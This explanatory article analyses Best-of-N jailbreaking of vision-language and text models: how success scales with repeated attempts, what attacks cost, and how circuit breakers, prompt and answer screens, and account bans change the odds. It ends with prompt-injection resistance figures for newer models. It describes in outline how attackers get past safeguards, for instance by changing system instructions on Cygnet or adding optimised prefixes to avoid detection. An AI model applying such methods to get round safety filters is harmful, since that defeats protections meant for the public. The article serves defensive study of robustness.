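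Even if the power law continued, reaching a high success rate could take a very large number of attempts. Suppose the image curve for Gemini 1.5 Pro had the slope that Schaeffer and colleagues found for typed requests to the same model, 0.256. Raising the success rate from 25% to 50% would then take a total of about 110,000 attempts per request, and reaching 90% would take about 170 million. These numbers would be lower if the slope steepened, as Biroli found, but 90% would be impossible if too many requests were unbreakable. An attacker with somewhat more than 7,200 attempts would probably break more requests, but the data don't show that every request would break.

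## What does this show about black-box robustness, and which defences help?

Best-of-N jailbreaking doesn't need a model's gradients, so attackers can use it even when a company keeps the weights private. They need only a program that varies the images, money for the queries and an account that stays open. Hughes and colleagues used this method to get harmful answers to at least a quarter of the requests on every VLM they attacked, so hiding the weights did not make those models robust.

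Keeping the weights private does help in another way, because attackers must then send every attempt through the company's servers, where the company can screen the request, check the answer and close the account. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, as often as they like and without a filter. The image experiments barely tested these protections. Hughes and colleagues switched off Google's optional filter and did not simulate a service that bans users after repeated refusals. Their results are therefore better evidence about the models than about a closely guarded service.

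### What a single attempt can miss

Feng and colleagues point out that most safety benchmarks try each harmful request once or a few times. If a model refuses all 159 HarmBench requests on one attempt each, the tester can conclude only that the average success probability per attempt is probably below about 1.9%. Even a much lower probability could let an attacker succeed given thousands of attempts.

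Even an exact average success rate per attempt would not be enough to predict the ASR after repeated attempts. Two models could each give a harmful answer on 0.1% of attempts, the first with *p* = 0.001 on every request and the second by always answering one request in 1,000 and never answering the others. After 1,000 attempts per request, the ASR would be 63% on the first model and still 0.1% on the second.

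Feng and colleagues found that, on GPT-4.1 mini, the text version of Best-of-N had a lower success rate on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, which uses a model trained to write jailbreaks. After 1,000 attempts, Best-of-N had the higher rate, at 93% against 75% (89% against 72% with a second grader). The same reversal could presumably happen between two models or two defences, and a single-attempt test would then favour the one that is weaker against an attacker who tries many times.

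### How a defence changes the curve

Suppose a defence divides every request's *p* by the same number *c*. As long as *p* is small, the attacker then needs about *c* times as many attempts to reach the same ASR. Replacing N with N/*c* in the power law gives

−log(ASR) = *a* × (N/*c*)^(−*b*) = (*a* × *c*^*b*) × N^(−*b*)

The constant *a* rises by a factor of *c*^*b*, and the slope *b* stays the same. If *c* is 500 and *b* is 0.3, *a* becomes about 6.5 times larger. An ASR of 80% would fall to 24% for the same number of attempts, but an attacker who made 500 times as many attempts would get back to 80%.

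Such a defence mainly makes the attack more expensive. Hughes and colleagues paid about $9 to try 100 typed versions of each of the 159 requests on GPT-4o, including the grading. At the same prices, 500 times as many attempts would cost about $4,300, which might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded group.

A defence that reduces *p* to zero for some requests caps the ASR. If it does this for 40% of requests, the ASR cannot exceed 60%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Limiting attempts does not change how the ASR rises with each attempt, but it stops the attacker sooner.

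The slope changes when a defence protects hard requests more than easy ones. If a defence turned every *p* into *p*², so that 0.1 became 0.01 and 0.001 became 0.000001, the slope *b* would halve. If *b* was originally 0.3, ten times as many attempts would then cut −log(ASR) by 29% instead of 50%.

Limiting attempts and lowering *p* can work much better together than separately. A request with *p* = 0.01 has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, so a limit of 100 does little on its own. A defence that divides *p* by 500 only delays an attacker who can make unlimited attempts. Together, the two defences reduce the chance of success to 0.2%.

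### Training the model to resist

Hughes and colleagues ran the text attack on a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a kind of training meant to disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. The ASR reached 52% within 10,000 attempts, compared with 94% on Llama 3.1 8B, which has no circuit breakers. The defence probably did more than make every request harder by the same factor, because the ranking of requests by difficulty had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the rankings for other models.

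In an online comment, Hughes wrote that circuit breakers changed the slope "a bit" compared with Llama 3. This is weak evidence, because the curve for Llama 3 was not a straight line and so has no single slope to compare with. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of an attack, had not changed the slope for many-shot jailbreaking, another text attack.

The team also attacked Cygnet, a commercial system from the security company Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences. The standard text attack reached an ASR of only 5% within 6,000 attempts, but this rose to 67% after the team changed the model's standing instructions. Cygnet cut off 90% of the answers that the grader flagged, but only after some harmful information had come out. Interrupting an answer therefore helps little if the user can already read the part before the interruption.

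Hughes and colleagues give no false-refusal rate for either defence, though they noticed during the experiments that Cygnet refused more often, even when the request was harmless. They did not test either defence with images.

Longer reasoning may also help. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that, without any adversarial training, letting OpenAI reasoning models reason for longer could make them more robust, though not in every setting. Hughes described o1-mini's results on typed requests as similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The NeurIPS abstract gives no figure for o1.

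### Screening requests and answers

In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025), Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues put a second model in front of the target and asked it whether each prompt was dangerous or looked like a jailbreak attempt. As this filter, they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged each prompt five times, and Llama 3 8B, which judged it 25 times. A vote to block counted twice as much as a vote to allow.

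They tested the screen on 1,045 altered prompts that Hughes and colleagues had published as successful jailbreaks, and both versions blocked all of them. They then repeated the text attack on an undefended Llama 3 8B, where 26,946 of 795,000 altered prompts (3.4%) succeeded. From a random 1,000 of those successes, the Claude screen missed one and the Llama screen missed two. The screening model did not have to be better than the model it protected, since the Llama screen was also Llama 3 8B.

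Claude blocked none of 250 normal prompts and Llama blocked only one. But with so few prompts, the actual rate of false refusals could be as high as 1.5% for Claude and 2.2% for Llama, which would mean many refusals on a service with millions of users. Each prompt also needs 5 or 25 extra model calls, although about 12 seemed to be enough for Llama.

Armstrong and colleagues expect the screen to make the attack about 500 times harder without changing the slope, although the 99.7% effectiveness they cite would make it only about 330 times harder. But Hughes expected classifiers on inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly. Who is right depends on whether the screen makes mistakes equally often on all requests.

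Across all the tests, the Claude screen missed seven of 4,635 altered prompts. All seven asked for racist, pornographic or politically slanted writing, and none asked for technical instructions. The screen may give little protection against some requests and nearly complete protection against others, including the more dangerous ones. Seven misses are too few to be sure, and one of the two successful jailbreaks that the Llama screen missed asked for help with a crime.

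Armstrong and colleagues tested only text and left images for future work. A screen for typographic images would have to read the words in them, and a quick check of visual statistics may not be enough. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) tested two such statistics on a different attack, which combines many small pictures into one image. Neither the variety of pixel values nor the size of the compressed file reliably separated the attack images from harmless photographs of the same size.

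Checking the answer avoids this difficulty because a harmful answer is text whether the request was typed or drawn. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, a small filter flagged most of the harmful answers from one image attack and rarely flagged refusals. Refusals are easy to recognise as harmless, so the low flag rate on refusals is weak evidence of how often the filter would block useful answers to legitimate questions.

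The results for text were less encouraging. When Armstrong and colleagues had Llama 3 8B check answers instead of prompts, it blocked only 760 of 1,000, although some of the others may not have been very harmful. But it blocked the answers to all three jailbreaks the prompt screens missed, which is a reason to use both checks.

Companies now use screens of this kind. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with separate classifiers that look for misuse, including jailbreak attempts, and stop the main model from responding when they find it. Tests without these classifiers would understate how well the full service is protected.

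### Would anyone notice thousands of attempts?

The main objection to treating Best-of-N as a practical threat is that it is conspicuous. An attacker sends the same forbidden request thousands of times, and the model refuses nearly every time. The pictures look different but contain the same words, so a company could easily spot the repetition by transcribing them.

An imperfect screen is also more useful when an attacker has to make repeated attempts. Suppose a screen wrongly flags 0.4% of ordinary prompts, as the Llama screen did, and the company suspends an account after five flags. If false flags are independent, an ordinary user who sends 100 prompts has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of suspension. An attacker whose prompts are flagged 99.8% of the time would almost always be suspended after five or six prompts. In practice, false flags would cluster among people whose work involves alarming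 questions, such as nurses and security researchers, so the company would need a way to review their cases.

The usual reply is that an attacker often needs far fewer than thousands of attempts, which is true of many models for typed requests. Hughes and colleagues report that 53% to 71% of successes on the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 of 10,000 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models.

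They give no such share for images. One can estimate it roughly by working back along the power law from the final image attack success rate, using the slopes that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to typed requests (0.26 to 0.49).

| Model | ASR at 100 attempts, typed text (measured) | ASR at 100 attempts, images (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 35–68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 4–30% |
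| GPT-4o | 49% | 1–17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 0–3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 0–9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 0–1% |

If these estimates are roughly right, the reply is much weaker for images. Except on Claude 3 Opus, most successes would have come after the hundredth attempt, which gives a company time to notice the attack. The estimates assume that image curves have the same slopes as text curves, which nobody has shown.

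They also cover only the basic attack. Adding an optimised prefix to the image can reduce the attempts needed to a few, as it did on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Monitoring for large numbers of attempts would not catch that, though a filter that checks each request still might.

No one seems to have published measurements of how account bans or rate limits affect Best-of-N jailbreaking. Companies can at least search their records after an attack. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content. That review doesn't show how quickly the company's monitoring would catch an attack in progress. A limit on attempts works only if the company can tell when several accounts belong to the same attacker.

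### Newer models

No published study appears to have tested the image version of Best-of-N on the leading commercial models of late 2026. The closest tests use other image attacks and far fewer attempts. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, plain typographic images succeeded on 5% to 12% of HarmBench requests within five attempts on GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

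Chen and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on 313 harmful requests, with one to three attempts at each. On Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, two versions of the same attack image that differed in padding and borders had success rates 19 percentage points apart. They tried each version only once per request, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that incidental visual details can affect whether attacks succeed on models released after 2024.

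*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran a larger test of Anthropic's recent models, using four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most of the attacks, but they remained more vulnerable than the overall averages suggested. A panel of three models checked every apparent success.

Some developers now report how success grows with the number of attempts, though for prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that a model reads for its user, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, at least one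 of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. We would expect this slower rise if some targets are much harder than others, as with jailbreaks.

Results also depend heavily on the environment in which the model works. According to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 (the safety report published with the model), one injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

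Later models did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures measure resistance to hidden instructions, not refusal of harmful requests from the user, so they can't replace a jailbreak test with images.

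Reporting of this kind is still uncommon. VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, including Anthropic's May 2026 card, and found that only Anthropic showed how the success of prompt injection changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.
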